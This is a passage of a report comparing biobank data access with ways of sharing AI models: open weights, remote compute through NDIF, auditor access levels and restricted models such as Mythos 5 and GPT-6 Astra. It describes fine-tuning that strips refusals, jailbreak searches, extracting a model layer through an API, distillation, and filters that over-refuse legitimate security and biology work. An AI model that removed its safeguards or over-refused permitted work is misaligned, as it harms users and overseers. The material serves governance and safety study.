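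The third condition gives UK Biobank leverage over the 700 institutions with unconfirmed deletions, because a university that wants its current researchers back on the platform has a strong reason to answer UK Biobank's reminders. It gives no leverage over institutions that no longer use UK Biobank, because they have no access to lose. The condition may also penalise a researcher whose own records are in order because another department failed to confirm a deletion years ago.

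All projects and computing credits will be extended by six months. That roughly covers late April to late October, so it would not fully compensate a group that regained access later, and it cannot change a doctoral student's university deadline.

The platform did not reopen in September. On 14 September, a researcher asked on the page announcing the plan whether existing projects could at least resume analysis without downloads. UK Biobank referred users to a further update.

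On 22 October, Collins announced that an independent cybersecurity company had confirmed the platform met security requirements. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report of 13 November, UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the national bodies that control the health data. It planned to contact lead researchers as soon as it received approval and readmit them in stages.

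SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* lists some of the new controls. Researchers will have to log in with two-factor authentication, and the platform will log them out after 15 minutes without activity. Some researchers remain barred because they have not removed participant data from their private code repositories.

These login controls should make it harder to use a stolen password or a colleague's unattended computer, but they would not stop a registered researcher from logging in and letting someone else use the computer, or from sharing the second code along with the password. The accounts from Second Xiangya and Tongji do not make clear whether the registered researchers had lent their logins or lost control of them.

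The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertises a 16 December session in which a UK Biobank training officer is due to discuss the dataset's "staged reopening" and what researchers may take off the platform. Neither this notice nor Caixin's report mentions anyone who has regained access. UK Biobank had passed its outside security review by mid-November, but there was still no public sign that any researcher was using the platform again.

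## 2019 to 2026: AI developers choose between weight files and remote access

In June 2026, the AI developer Anthropic switched off two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for users everywhere. The US government had issued an export control directive to suspend access to them, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to the technology site tbreak. Like UK Biobank in April, Anthropic could cut off access because users worked on a system it controlled. If Anthropic had published the models' weights, it could not have cut off access for people who had already downloaded them.

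### What a weight file lets its holder do

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers. In each layer it combines the numbers with weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. The results at each layer, called activations, change with every prompt. After the last layer, the computer calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

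A text-only interface shows the user the chosen tokens and nothing else. Someone with the weight file can see every step.

The size of the file is

file size in bytes = number of weights × bytes per weight

Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. At two bytes each, its 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes, which would take 1.8 hours to download at one gigabit per second. Running such a model is harder than copying it. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a model with 530 billion weights needs one terabyte of memory on specialised processors, spread over several machines.

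| Action | With the weight file | Through a text-only interface |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | On any suitable machine, for as long as the holder likes | Only while the developer offers it |
| Read or change activations | Yes | No |
| See the probability of each token | Yes | No, unless the developer adds this |
| Retrain the model | Yes | No, unless the developer offers a tuning service |
| Keep the same version for years | Yes | Only if the developer keeps it running |
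| Pass the model to someone else | Yes | No |

Retraining is useful for research, but it is also the main danger in releasing weights. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples removed this protection almost entirely. Someone with the file can also run the model without the separate filters a developer would put around a hosted one.

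### From GPT-2 to LLaMA

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published the weights of only the smallest of its four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce misleading text in bulk. It released the others in stages, which gave other people time to prepare, but even the largest version's weights were public by November.

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private in 2020 and offered the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers. It also decided which uses to permit. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, suggests that a neutral third party could make such decisions instead, and that developers could give researchers special logins with deeper access than ordinary customers have.

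*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the approach its name. Under structured access, people use a model without receiving its weights. The developer has to restrict harmful uses and stop users from getting around the restrictions by altering or reverse engineering the model. Shevlane thought cloud services suited this best, since a developer has little control over software on somebody else's computer.

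Meta tried an arrangement closer to the old biobank downloads. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, and sent the files to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, someone posted a public download link. Meta could ask websites to remove copies but could not recall the ones people already had. It released the next version, Llama 2, openly that July.

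Vetting each recipient becomes less effective as their number grows. If every recipient independently has a probability p of leaking the file, the probability of at least one leak among n recipients is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the file (an invented figure), sharing it with 1,000 people gives a 63% chance of at least one leak. One leak is enough to lose control of the file, because anyone who obtains it can make more copies.

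### What researchers could not do from outside

By 2023, most leading models were available only through interfaces. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examined how this affected safety research. It classified 66 papers by subject and by how the researchers had accessed the models they studied.

| Research area | Models from the researchers' own organisation | API only | Openly released models | A mixture |
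|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models behave as intended) | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation (measuring abilities and safety) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability (explaining internal workings) | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual inputs) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

No alignment or interpretability paper in the sample relied only on an API. Alignment researchers usually retrain a model, and interpretability researchers need its activations. The counts overstate the share of work done inside companies, because the search began with papers from five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them.

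Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven of them, all at universities, said access often decided which projects they took on. One said some projects were impossible without a practical way to retrain the model, because they were meant to study how retraining changed its behaviour. Others wanted to study abilities that only the largest models had, and found the open models of the time too weak.

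Eight interviewees complained that they did not know enough about the models they were using. Bucknall and Trager describe one author who attributed a model's behaviour to a training method that, it turned out, had not been used. Preventing this mistake would have taken a sentence from the developer about how the model was trained, not more access to the model's answers.

They recommended research APIs that give trusted researchers token probabilities, retraining, stable versions, related models of different sizes, and better information about training. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also recommends that policymakers create an access programme with an independent mediator, so that a company can't choose which researchers examine its models.

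Casper and colleagues make a more general argument about audits with what they call black-box access, where the auditor can only send prompts and read answers. The auditor can prove that a failure exists by finding a prompt that causes it, but cannot rule out a failure because it is impossible to try every prompt.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model flatters users by adjusting its answers to their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare the answers given to conservatives and liberals, but the model might still behave differently on the next prompt. With access to the activations, the auditor can use classifiers to look for any trace of the user's politics, which the model would need in order to adjust its answers this way. Finding no trace is stronger evidence that the model doesn't do this, though the classifiers might have been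 too weak to detect one. Casper and colleagues describe these methods as imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, another 2024 paper on audits, is more favorable to black-box access. It argues that such access is the minimum an informative audit needs, carries less risk than deeper access, and yields results that match how the system behaves in practice. It does not settle when auditors need deeper access. The two papers are compatible, since a prompt-based test can be a sound way to find problems even if it cannot reliably show that there are none.

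### Studying an open model instead

Researchers would have less need for access to a closed model's internals if they could learn about it by studying an open one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can, using eleven models, some open and some available only through APIs.

One test used yes-or-no questions about short passages. The researchers measured a model's answer by its log-odds:

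log-odds = log(probability of yes) − log(probability of no)

They then removed one sentence from the prompt and measured again. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, or log-odds of 2.2. If removing a sentence lowers the probability to 0.6, or log-odds of 0.4, that sentence contributed 1.8 to the log-odds. Repeating this for every sentence shows which parts of a passage the model's answer depends on.

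For pairs of one open and one closed model, median agreement was 0.67 on answers and only 0.40 on which sentences mattered, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even the figure for answers is inflated, because two models that both answer correctly will agree for that reason alone. For one open Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-4o, agreement on answers was 0.66 over all the questions, but it fell to 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups of questions that shared a correct answer.

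An open model may therefore give the same answer for different reasons, and interpretability researchers want to know those reasons. But these were simple classification tasks on models from 2025 or earlier. Chlenski and colleagues, who work at Meta, could not include the Claude or GPT-5 families because their interfaces do not provide token probabilities.

### Sending an experiment to the model

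Instead of downloading the weights, researchers can send their code to the machine that holds them. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service led by Northeastern University, lets them do this with software called NNsight. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built both and explain how the system works.

A researcher downloads an outline of the model that lists its layers but not their weights. On her laptop, she writes ordinary Python code that states which layer to read or change and what to do there. NNsight records her instructions as a graph of the operations and the points where they connect to the model, then sends it to NDIF. The server runs the model, applies her operations at those points, and returns only the values she marked for saving.

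In one example, the researcher gives an 8-billion-weight Llama model the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three values in a middle layer to 10. This reverses the meaning of the output, so the model may produce "lie" instead of "truth". The instructions take three lines of code. The same method lets her copy activations from one prompt into another to see which affect the answer, calculate gradients (how much a small change in each number would alter the result), or train small additions to the model.

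Her changes apply only to her own run, which lets many people share one loaded model instead of each setting up a cluster. In tests, running an experiment remotely was faster than running it on the team's own machine once a model had about 3 billion weights. Below that size, sending messages took more time than running remotely saved.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that 61% of those published since February 2023 used weak models, even though much better open ones existed. They attribute part of this gap to the engineering work that a large model requires. NDIF was a response to the gap, and its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models NDIF hosts. The service is free, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, only researchers and educational users with a US affiliation or collaborator can use the publicly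 funded machines.

NDIF users cannot directly access a model's stored weights. This restriction has not been seriously tested as a way to keep weights secret, because every model NDIF hosts is open and a thief could download it elsewhere. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could use the same design for closed models and encourage them to do so. They also mention Garçon, Anthropic's internal system for similar experiments. Garçon runs whatever code the researcher writes, so strangers could not safely share one copy of a model on it.

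In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024), David Bau, who leads NDIF, suggests further protecting closed models by limiting how much data may leave the service. Stealing the weights would then take all users' combined data allowance for many months or years.

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2,000 gigabytes. To make stealing it take at least two years, a developer would have to limit downloads to about 2.7 gigabytes a day across all users, or 27 megabytes each for 100 users. The activations of Llama 3.1 405B for one token at one layer take up about 33 kilobytes, so each user could download roughly 800 sets of activations a day. That is very little for someone who wants to analyse millions of sets on a university computer. Researchers who do their calculations on the server and save only a few averages would have ample room. The limit works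 much better for weights than it would for health records, because the file worth stealing is so large.

### Retraining a model without holding it

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in 2023, customers uploaded examples and OpenAI tuned the model on its own machines. Customers then received the name of the tuned version, which they could use but not download.

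Many fine-tuning systems leave the original weights alone and train a small addition called an adapter. For one layer, the calculation is

new weights = W + B × A

W is the original table of weights, and A and B are two much thinner tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If A and B are each only eight numbers wide, they contain 65,536 weights in total, about 0.4% as many. A provider can therefore keep one copy of the model and a separate adapter (A and B) for each customer.

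A customer who downloaded the adapter for a closed model could not run it without the original weights, W, but the adapter's shape would reveal something about the model's design. The provider has little to gain from releasing it. If the original model is open, the provider can let customers download the tuned weights, since anyone can already get the original ones.

Fine-tuning services give researchers less freedom than a weight file. Bucknall and Trager distinguish three kinds of fine-tuning: training on example answers, training with a goal the researcher writes, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers that are then scored. Almost three-quarters of the alignment papers they studied used some kind of fine-tuning. They asked developers to offer at least training on example answers and to explain what their services did, because a researcher who doesn't know how a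 company tuned a model can't say why its behaviour changed.

A customer may also upload harmful examples to the service, which can bring back the danger that withholding the weights was meant to avoid. The provider can inspect the examples, test the resulting model and delete it, but these safeguards don't apply to someone who has the weight file.

### Evaluators inside the company

Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for an arrangement in which outsiders can run any analysis on a model but can't copy its weights. In their comparison of techniques, it allows every test that having the weights would allow, so auditors with this access would have little need for the weight file. But designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is an unsolved problem, and they suggest two alternatives.

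The first is to give auditors a mock model and mock data for writing their tests, then run the finished tests on the real ones. OpenSAFELY uses dummy patient records similarly. The second is to give auditors full access in a secure room on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites on similar terms. Auditors would sign confidentiality agreements, as employees already do. Casper and colleagues suspect that employees pose a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors would, because rival companies keep hiring them.

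*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators still usually had black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. They often had only days to test a model. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, received less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such a short period leaves little time to correct a faulty test and run it again.

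Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators can use | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, with minimal information about the model | A minor update or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Some internal values, with substantial information | A significant jump in abilities |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients and fine-tuning, with comprehensive information | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the result |

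They think these levels match three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, but this reading is not official. They also expect companies to be able to manage the security risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and escorted visits. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, offers companies a matrix for matching kinds of access to the risks they bring.

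In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator would have more time than a visitor with a week's access. How much more they could learn would depend on whether the company let them examine and retrain the model or only sit closer to the people who do.

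### Restricted models in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it limited access because the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026). The partners were to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

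In June, Anthropic released the next version in two forms, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for the partners. According to Anthropic, they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When the company's filters flag a Fable 5 user's request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic removes some of these filters for Mythos 5 partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release.

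The filters also affect legitimate work. Anthropic says they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they cover most requests about biology and chemistry, so biologists would encounter them far more often than most users. Anthropic planned to give a small number of life scientists access to a version without those filters.

Most of the evidence that the filters work comes from Anthropic. It says that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past all the filters, and found none. It also says that the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. If someone does get past the filters, the developer of a hosted model can quickly improve them.

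Anthropic kept the same arrangement for version 5.1 on 1 September. Its *System Card* (2026) again describes one model in two configurations, and eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was limited to certain US organisations.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The rating means that, with suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to make the model generally available but to limit advanced security work to a small group of testers at first. Approved defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

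Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described two tiers of the programme for earlier models. Daybreak Blue provided OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level security filters, and Daybreak Red provided a specialised version for more advanced research. Defenders had complained that ordinary models refused too many of their requests. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to admit more defenders, since Fortune (2026) reported that the company regards cyber defence sales as a critical source of revenue.

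In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden security work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra's training did not stop about one in twelve of these requests, OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors accounts.

These programmes are structured access in Shevlane's sense, but they do little for the researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed. Mythos partners get answers that other users don't, but neither company offers partners the activations in its announcement. The programmes are meant for securing software or doing biology, not for studying the model. A forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, argues that a gap may open between what company employees and outside safety researchers can use, and that outsiders should prioritise closing it.

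Other developers still publish weights. Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026, the Hindustan Times reported. The Chinese company Xiaomi followed with its MiMo-V2.6 models in September, according to SiliconANGLE. Researchers can download, examine and retrain these models without asking anyone. But they are different models from Mythos and Astra, and Chlenski and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about applying findings from one group to the other.

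### What can leak through an interface

Remote access can reveal some information about a model even when its weights stay on the company's machines. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who can see token probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's size and design. They cite a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who used only the public API to recover the complete final layer of two of OpenAI's smaller models for less than $20 in fees.

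Nobody could have run either model from the one layer the researchers recovered, and they told the affected companies before publishing so that the companies could change their interfaces. But the result showed that a company could unknowingly reveal some of its weights through numbers it had considered harmless. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about interfaces for auditors. Sharing a small portion of the weights directly would probably be safe, but some calculations based on the weights could let a user reconstruct much more. They suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a particular request.

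Withholding token probabilities makes this kind of extraction harder. It also removes a feature that Bucknall and Trager recommended for researchers, and it prevented Chlenski and colleagues from testing Claude or GPT-5.

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, doesn't require probabilities. The new model has different weights, but it can acquire some of the original's abilities, and its developer can release it without the original's safeguards. The text is cheap, since at Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $50,000, plus a smaller charge for the prompts.

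Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distil Claude to train competing models in authoritarian countries. Outsiders can't easily check this claim about the company's rivals without the account records. Anthropic has responded with filters on Fable 5 that check for signs of distillation and send suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so that anyone collecting the answers gets those of a weaker model.

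Anthropic also now keeps all prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including those of business customers, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It promises not to train models on them and to log each time an employee views them. Customers with confidential data have to accept this or use another model. Researchers may face a different problem, because a careful evaluation, like distillation, can involve sending thousands of similar prompts and saving every answer. If a filter mistook the evaluation for distillation, some of the answers would come from Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it tells users when this happens, so a researcher could at least discard those answers.

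## How far the biobank experience applies to model weights

The argument for remote compute is much the same whether the custodian holds health records or an AI model. It rests on four premises:

1. The custodian can revoke access.
2. The custodian can see what users do.
3. The results that users take away contain less than the original data or weights.
4. Users can do their work on the custodian's machines.

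If all four hold, researchers can learn most of what they would learn from their own copy, and the custodian can still stop them. Biobanks have tried this with tens of thousands of users, but AI developers have much less experience letting outsiders study a model's internals this way. Even NDIF hosts only open models, so it has never had to keep weights secret.

### Revoking access

UK Biobank could close its platform in a morning, but it could not recall the copies on university servers or the tables that sellers had offered on Xianyu. Revoking access therefore works best for a custodian that has never handed out copies, such as All of Us.

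AI developers have seen the same contrast. Meta could not recall LLaMA after it leaked in 2023, while Anthropic shut off Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, Anthropic was responding to the US Commerce Department, which had reportedly given it 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model. The department has since lifted its restrictions but can reimpose them.

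Both shutdowns also stopped people who had done nothing wrong. A custodian has to know who its users are to bar only some of them. Biobanks can do this more easily because they approve researchers and institutions by name. A company that sells access to the public may not know its customers' nationalities, and could hardly check them all in 90 minutes.

A partial copy of a model is much less useful than a partial copy of a health dataset. Someone who keeps 1% of UK Biobank's rows after losing access still has the full records of 5,000 people, but nobody can run a model with 1% of its weights. Health records also stay sensitive for much longer, since a diagnosis may embarrass a participant for life, while a stolen model loses value as better ones appear. Revoking access therefore protects weights more completely than health data, provided nobody has taken the whole file.

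### Seeing what users do

A custodian can record everything users do and still miss misuse. Despite the platform's logs and alerts, UK Biobank learned of the Xianyu listings from an anonymous email. If two of the exporters did use colleagues' logins, the logs would have shown the colleagues' names instead of theirs.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes some ways to improve monitoring. Software could learn how each registered user types and moves the cursor, then raise an alarm when somebody else seems to be at the keyboard. This might have caught the borrowed logins, but the software needs months of data on each user first. A custodian could also plant decoy records that legitimate work should not use, and watch for anyone opening them. That would suit a library of separate files better than a biobank's tables, because the blood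 pressure regression reads all 500,000 rows, including any decoys.

On an AI platform, the developer can see every prompt or line of code that researchers submit, but may be unable to tell what it is for. A safety researcher might switch off a model's refusals to study how they work, and someone planning to misuse the model could run the same code. In a biobank, an outgoing file with one row per participant breaks the rules whatever the researcher intended. AI developers have fewer rules that simple, so they have to rely more on vetting people and projects.

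### What the results contain

The thirty-one numbers from the blood pressure regression contain far less information than the table they were computed from. But Homer's test shows that even averages can reveal that someone is a participant, and if nobody checks a "result", it can contain the whole table.

Results from experiments on a model can be just as small. A researcher might compare how strongly one part of the model responds to true and false statements, and take away only a few averages, which nobody could use to rebuild the model. Some outputs reveal more, since a competitor can train a new model on a large number of the original model's answers (distillation).

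The size of the weights does little to protect them. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. By the transfer-time formula used earlier for genomes, copying it at one gigabit per second takes

8 × 1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

A 30-petabyte biobank would take 7.6 years to download at the same speed. Genomes moved onto platforms partly because distributing them was impractical. Model weights are easy to distribute, so whether they stay on a platform depends on the developer's policy and security.

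Health tables are also small, and the data exposed on GitHub and listed on Xianyu involved tables of diagnoses and other measurements. The leaked data that UK Biobank describes does not include whole genomes. Their size may have protected them, but UK Biobank had also blocked researchers from downloading them from the start, so it is unclear which protection mattered more.

The large size of model weights helps protect them from slow theft through a research interface, so the download cap that David Bau proposed suits weights better than health tables. But a cap applies only to people using the interface. An employee or intruder who can reach the file directly might need only the 2.2 hours to copy it.

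### Doing the work remotely

Routine genetics is cheap on biobanks' cloud platforms, but imaging researchers objected to the cost and the missing tools. Many of them already had suitable computers at their universities.

Researchers who want to study the largest AI models are less likely to have suitable machines. Many laboratories could download a trillion-parameter model but not run it, so remote compute would let them do research they currently can't.

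Comparing models is also easier than combining biobanks. Geneticists lose some rare variants when they can't put UK Biobank and All of Us participants in one table, but an AI researcher can compare two companies' models by running the same prompts on each, without bringing the weights together. Some experiments need both sets of weights, such as finding what changed between two versions of a model, but the same developer usually owns both versions and could host them side by side.

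Training is harder to support in a trusted research environment (TRE). Bloomfield and colleagues consider TREs proven at scale in health research, but not for large AI training runs, which may need special computing clusters. Like the imaging researchers, someone who retrains a model hundreds of times would have to pay for each attempt. Even a cheap experiment can become impossible to repeat if the developer retires the model, as All of Us retired its oldest data versions. A company has stronger financial reasons to stop running a model that few customers use than a biobank has to retire old data.

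### When the answers themselves are dangerous

A biobank wants researchers to publish their results, but an AI developer may want to withhold some of a model's ordinary answers, such as a working attack on a hospital's software or the design of a more transmissible virus. An airlock that stops a terabyte of weights from leaving could still let through a page of text containing such an answer.

Filters may not solve this, particularly in biology. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological design will do, so a filter may fail to recognise a new threat. It proposes verifying users instead, in three tiers modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. Verification helps little, though, if approved users share their accounts.

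Many people who study a model don't need to see its dangerous answers. A researcher could send the model a thousand requests for attack code, have the server score each response, and export only the refusal rate. The responses would stay on the server, just as patients' records stay within OpenSAFELY.

It would not help a vaccine designer, since the design is the result she needs. The developer has to decide whether to trust her with it. Giving her the weights would require the same trust and would also let her remove the filters, so the objection is not a reason to prefer open weights, but it does mean that remote compute needs more than an output check.

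### When similar weights may soon be public

If a developer restricts access to its model's weights, another company can still train a model with similar abilities and publish those weights. If this happens within months, the first developer will have inconvenienced researchers for a short period of protection. UK Biobank doesn't have this problem, because other biobanks' data are about other people and can't substitute for its participants' records.

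The value of the delay depends on what people do with it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that its partners could find and fix flaws in important software. Any flaw they fix before a similar open model appears will stay fixed afterwards. Some dangers can't be fixed this way. For example, a few months may not be enough to develop a vaccine against a virus that nobody has designed yet.

The gap between open and restricted models may also be different for one dangerous ability than for general ability. Bloomfield and colleagues report that Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, did poorly on viruses that infect humans because its developers had left such viruses out of the training data. A new open model could match a restricted one at coding or mathematics but lack the ability that led to the restriction.

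But the objection does weaken the case for keeping weights private indefinitely. Once equally dangerous weights are public, releasing an older model adds little risk and could let safety researchers study that exact model instead of an imperfect substitute. A developer could offer remote compute at first and review the decision at fixed intervals, much as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

### When the host has an interest in the findings

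UK Biobank benefits when researchers publish discoveries from its data, but an AI developer may lose customers or draw scrutiny from regulators if researchers publish a serious flaw in its model. A developer that hosts the research environment could reject an awkward project, delay it, or watch the experiment and change the model before the paper came out. A researcher with a copy of the weights could work without the developer watching.

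The best arrangement would give the host technical control but not control over the research. GovAI and Mozilla have both suggested letting an independent body choose the researchers. The developer could also adopt the All of Us rule that researchers must give two weeks' notice before publishing but do not need approval. The notice would give the company time to fix a security flaw. A public log like OpenSAFELY's, if it included rejected projects, would help outsiders notice if the company kept rejecting projects on one subject.

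A university or public institute could go further and host the weights itself. This would remove much of the developer's influence, but it would create another place where someone could steal them.

An independent host also creates a record that others can use. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) criticises a project that trained a model on NHS patient records in an environment managed by NHS England. The campaign group says the team had not asked to take any results out before the project was paused, and asks what the team based its public claims of success on. The researchers may have an answer, but the group could ask the question only because someone other than the research team controlled what left the environment.

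### Four ways to share a model

The table compares a developer's main options. Internal access means researchers can read and change a model's activations without receiving its weights.

| | Open weights | Weights under contract | Remote compute with internal access | Text-only interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest biobank arrangement | Published summary statistics | Downloads under a Material Transfer Agreement | A TRE with an airlock | A public website with aggregate figures |
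| Can the developer revoke access? | No | Only if recipients delete their copies | Yes | Yes |
| What can the developer see? | Nothing | What recipients report | Code, logs and outgoing results | Prompts and answers |
| What can get out? | The whole model | The whole model, if one recipient leaks it | Approved results and anything the checks miss | Answers, including harmful ones |
| What can researchers do? | Any experiment they can afford | Any experiment they can afford and the contract permits | Most experiments, if the host supplies the tools and computing power | Test the model's behaviour |
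| Who can block a study? | Nobody | The developer, by refusing the file | The developer or an independent host | The developer, by closing the account |

Sending weights under contract is a poor way to serve a large research community, because the risk of a leak grows with every copy. It could still suit a few well-protected institutions. If each recipient has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, as in the earlier example, the risk from five recipients is only about 0.5%.

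A developer can also combine access arrangements. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives two examples. Anyone can use a version of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, through an interface, and researchers with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. Evolutionary Scale offers its protein model ESM3 through an interface and publishes a smaller version for academic research.

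Carter and Butchello, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US security organisation, propose sorting biological AI tools by level of risk. Developers would publish only the lowest-risk tools in full. Users of the others would have to show that they were legitimate, and riskier tools would require stricter checks. The checks could be lighter for people who use a tool through an interface hosted by the developer than for those who receive the whole model, because the developer can monitor use of the hosted tool and keep its safeguards in place. Developers could therefore give more people access without distributing more copies of the model.

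They also point out that hiding the weights achieves little if the code and training data are public and training is affordable, since a competent user can then build an equivalent model. For a small biological model, the developer may need to control the data as well.

### Models trained on participants' records

The biobank's choice and the AI developer's choice overlap when researchers train a model on biobank data, because the weights are a research result that may also contain a copy of part of the data.

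Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives higher probabilities to sequences like those in the training data. If one participant has a very unusual series of diagnoses, the model may memorise it. Someone who knows the first few diagnoses could enter them and get the rest.

UK Biobank's Oversight Committee warned in June 2026 of "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a trained model to reproduce participants' records. The committee reported no cases and did not estimate how often this might happen, but it wanted the matter reviewed quickly.

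Delphi-2M, a model announced in 2025 and trained on data from about 400,000 UK Biobank participants, is a useful test case. The Decoder's *Delphi-2M predicts disease risks for over 1000 conditions using health records* explains that a user enters a person's past diagnoses and their age at each, along with details such as sex, weight and smoking. The model then estimates the daily chance of each of more than 1,000 conditions, and can simulate the rest of the person's medical history.

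The developers published the model's code on GitHub but withheld the weights for privacy reasons. Other researchers can obtain the weights through UK Biobank's access procedures, according to Diagnostics World News (2025). Fitzgerald, one of the developers, nevertheless told the publication that it was "difficult to imagine" anyone being identified from the weights.

Delphi-2M's size makes that plausible. If it has about two million weights, as its name suggests, that is only five per participant, too few to store everyone's history, though it could still memorise a few unusual ones. A model with a billion weights would have 2,500 per participant and could memorise far more. At four bytes each, Delphi-2M's weights would total only about 8 megabytes, so a limit on download size would do almost nothing to stop someone from downloading them.

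UK Biobank lets researchers decide whether their own models are safe to share. Under its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, researchers own the trained parameters but must return them to UK Biobank, which can offer them to other approved researchers. They may also give the model to outsiders unless it can retrieve participants' records, generate real or synthetic equivalents, or otherwise substitute for the data. Delphi-2M's simulated histories look very much like synthetic records, which would rule out unrestricted sharing. But researchers probably want to publish the models they are judging, and they may not know how to test them for memorisation.

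NIH is stricter. Its notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (March 2025) treats a generative model trained on controlled-access data, including its parameters, as a derivative of those data. Approved users may share the model only with collaborators who are also approved, and may not keep it when the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project if they still need the model. NIH presented these rules as interim and, in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), asked how to prevent leaks without holding back innovation.

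Some platforms do not allow researchers to export models. UK LLC, a trusted research environment for data from British population studies, announced in December 2025 that researchers could ask to import models but could not currently export them. All of Us also bans exporting models trained on participants' records.

An airlock alone would not ensure that exported weights are free of participants' data. A checker can see when a table has one row per participant, but can't tell by reading a weight file whether the model has memorised anybody, because the file is a long list of numbers either way. To test for memorisation, the checker would have to prompt the model repeatedly and compare its answers with the training records. Even then, failing to extract a record would not prove that nobody else could.

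Differential privacy, one of the measures the Oversight Committee wants researchers to examine, limits how much a model can depend on any one person. It adds random noise during training. In its simplest form, the guarantee is

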